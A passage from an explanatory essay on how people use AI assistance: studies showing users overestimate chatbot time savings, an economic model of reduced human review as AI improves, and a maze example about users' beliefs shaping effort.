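The best form of advice can also change under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and compared several kinds of assistance, such as showing the AI's recommendation at the start or only after the person had answered. Time pressure changed how people used each kind and which kinds helped most. How often a person accepted wrong advice was an important predictor of how they used the assistance. A format that works well for a relaxed user may therefore not suit one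 in a hurry, and the best format may differ from person to person.

### Effort saved and time misjudged

People also decide whether to ask for help. To use limited resources well, they should hand a task to an AI when doing it themselves would take more time and effort. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested how well people judge this on short tasks such as summarising an article or finding a spelling mistake. People expected a chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task. On average it saved no detectable time, but those who used it reported 0.61 points less effort on a seven-point scale.

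The same group's larger report, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), describes three studies with 2,691 people. In one, participants who could choose whether to use a chatbot used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would use it on 33% of the same tasks. On the easiest tasks, which included adding 27 and 56, the figures were 38% and 20%.

Another of the studies assigned people at random to work with the chatbot or without it, and asked others to predict the results.

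| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort saved by AI, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People judged their own speed well and mainly misjudged the AI's. They seem to have overlooked the time it took to write the prompt, which averaged 48.7 seconds. On the easy tasks, working with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a faster one would probably make little difference. In the group's other experiment, the model replied in only about three seconds, so people spent most of the time typing and reading.

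Yu, Cheng and colleagues call using AI on such tasks inefficient, which may be too harsh. AI did reduce effort, and taking ten extra seconds to avoid some thinking can be sensible. It is harder to defend people's wrong predictions of how long the tasks would take, and experience didn't correct them. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured this only minutes later, so the effect may not last.

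An agent that models people's effort therefore needs more than the actual benefits and drawbacks of help to predict who will ask for it. On the easy tasks, a model of somebody who wants to save time and knows how long the chatbot takes would predict no use. To predict the actual rate of 38%, the model must account for people's mistaken beliefs about time, the value they place on saving effort, or both.

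### Why people who work alone are a poor guide

Once people have help, they may also put less effort into their own part of the work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe this with an economic model. A worker spends a fixed time $t_0$ setting up each project. The AI attempts it and succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-q}$, where $q$ measures its capability. The worker then spends time $t$ on review, which corrects a failure with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. With $C$ hours available, the expected number of successful projects is

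$$R(t) = \left(1 - e^{-q-t}\right)\frac{C}{t + t_0}.$$

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount of review:

$$t + t_0 + 1 = e^{q+t}.$$

As $q$ rises, $t$ falls, reaching zero at $q = \ln(1 + t_0)$. A worker who makes the best use of limited time therefore does less on each project as the AI improves.

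Suppose $t_0 = 1$ and a designer has studied people working alone ($q = 0$), who spend 1.15 hours on each project after setting it up. The designer now adds an AI with $q = 0.5$, which succeeds 39% of the time by itself, and assumes that people will keep working as before.

| In 100 hours | Alone | With AI, predicted from working alone | With AI, after people adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per project after setting up | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
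| Chance that a project succeeds | 68% | 81% | 58% |
| Projects attempted | 47 | 47 | 74 |
| Successful projects | 32 | 38 | 42 |
| Failed projects | 15 | 9 | 31 |

The designer expects fewer failures but gets twice as many as before. The workers have not become careless, since they complete more successful projects than they could in any other way. If the projects are medical reports, though, the failures may matter far more than the extra output, and a designer who relied on data from people working alone would not predict them.

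The result is worse when workers overrate the AI. If its success rate improves from 10% to 18% but workers believe it has gone from 26% to 45%, they cut their review time so much that successful projects in 100 hours fall from 32 to 27, fewer than they would complete alone. This is the paradox in Qi and Wang's title. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit as it improves, but more slowly. The model has not been fitted to data, and it assumes that people can spend the time they save on more projects, but the chatbot studies support its premise that people misjudge what AI contributes.

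The maze has a similar trap. A helper that has studied people on their own knows that they find the far exit in the open maze, so it saves its paint for tangled ones. But suppose a visitor believes that the helper marks a far exit nine times out of ten when there is one. If they see no paint, the chance that the corridor leads out falls from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09.$$

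Two steps of search now have an expected gain of only 0.36 and an effort penalty of 0.8, so the visitor takes the near exit in a maze they used to solve. The helper's model of the visitor's effort was correct, but it left out what the visitor had come to expect of the helper. The helper could avoid this mistake by telling visitors that it leaves easy routes unmarked, or its designers could fit the model to people who already have its help.
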